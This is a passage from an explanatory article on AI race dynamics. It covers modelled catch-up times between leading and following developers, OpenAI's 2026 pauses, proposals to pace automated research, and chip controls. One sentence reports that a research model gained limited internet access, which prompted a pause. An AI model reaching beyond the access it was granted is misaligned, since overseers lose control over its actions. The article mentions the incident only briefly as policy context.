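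A follower that overtakes the leader may still not finish first. In one of Gan's examples, the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader waits three years before resuming. The follower is ahead by then, but the leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6, because a follower in front has no one to copy and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. A follower with as much compute as the leader would be far more dangerous, because it would catch up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

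### Leads that companies and governments change on purpose

A leader can also give up part of its lead voluntarily. OpenAI did so at least briefly in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the second pause.

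The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and each stopped only part of the company's work, so they set the company back by less than a month of ordinary progress. That is still noticeable in an industry where OpenAI's newest model had led for 67 days before its closest competitor released a competing model. If research ran at five times the normal pace, 25 days would produce about four months of ordinary progress. With automated research, a leader that pauses out of caution therefore loses more of its lead, unless its competitors pause too.

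Slowing down harms the leader much less than stopping if the follower depends on the leader's ideas. In Gan's main example, the leader normally puts half its compute into making its models more capable. It could cut that share to just under 1% and stay ahead indefinitely, because the follower would run out of things to copy. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stayed ahead, it would give up most of its margin, and the result depends on the follower doing little research of its own. That may be true of some Chinese companies, but not of Google or Anthropic.

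In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes pacing it by moving compute from the riskiest research to safety work or serving users. In Sytsma's model, wider use brings both income and better technology. A country that paced its research this way might therefore lose some of its lead in capability but keep or even increase its lead in income.

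IFP also wants the government to extend the American lead over China, so that the country can slow down later without falling behind. Its proposals include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation and better protection of model weights.

Anthropic argues for similar measures with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has adopted them and helped democracies put AI to use faster, so it leads by 12 to 24 months and can negotiate with China about safety from a strong position. In the other, it has done none of this, and Chinese companies have used American chips to catch up or even move ahead. Anthropic expects a close race to weaken safety, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. But Anthropic has an interest in hindering its competitors, and the paper presents only these two outcomes, leaving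 out, for example, a world where the controls tighten and China catches up anyway.

Gan estimates that halving the rate at which ideas spread would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by 25%, as chip controls might, would lengthen it to 13.5 months. These gains are useful, but neither measure comes close to doubling the catch-up time.

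A longer lead in models might not be enough for Anthropic's purposes either. The company warns that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services, and by selling cheap AI abroad. A law that holds back Chinese developers also doesn't change the gaps between American ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all be a year or two ahead of China, but still within months of each other.
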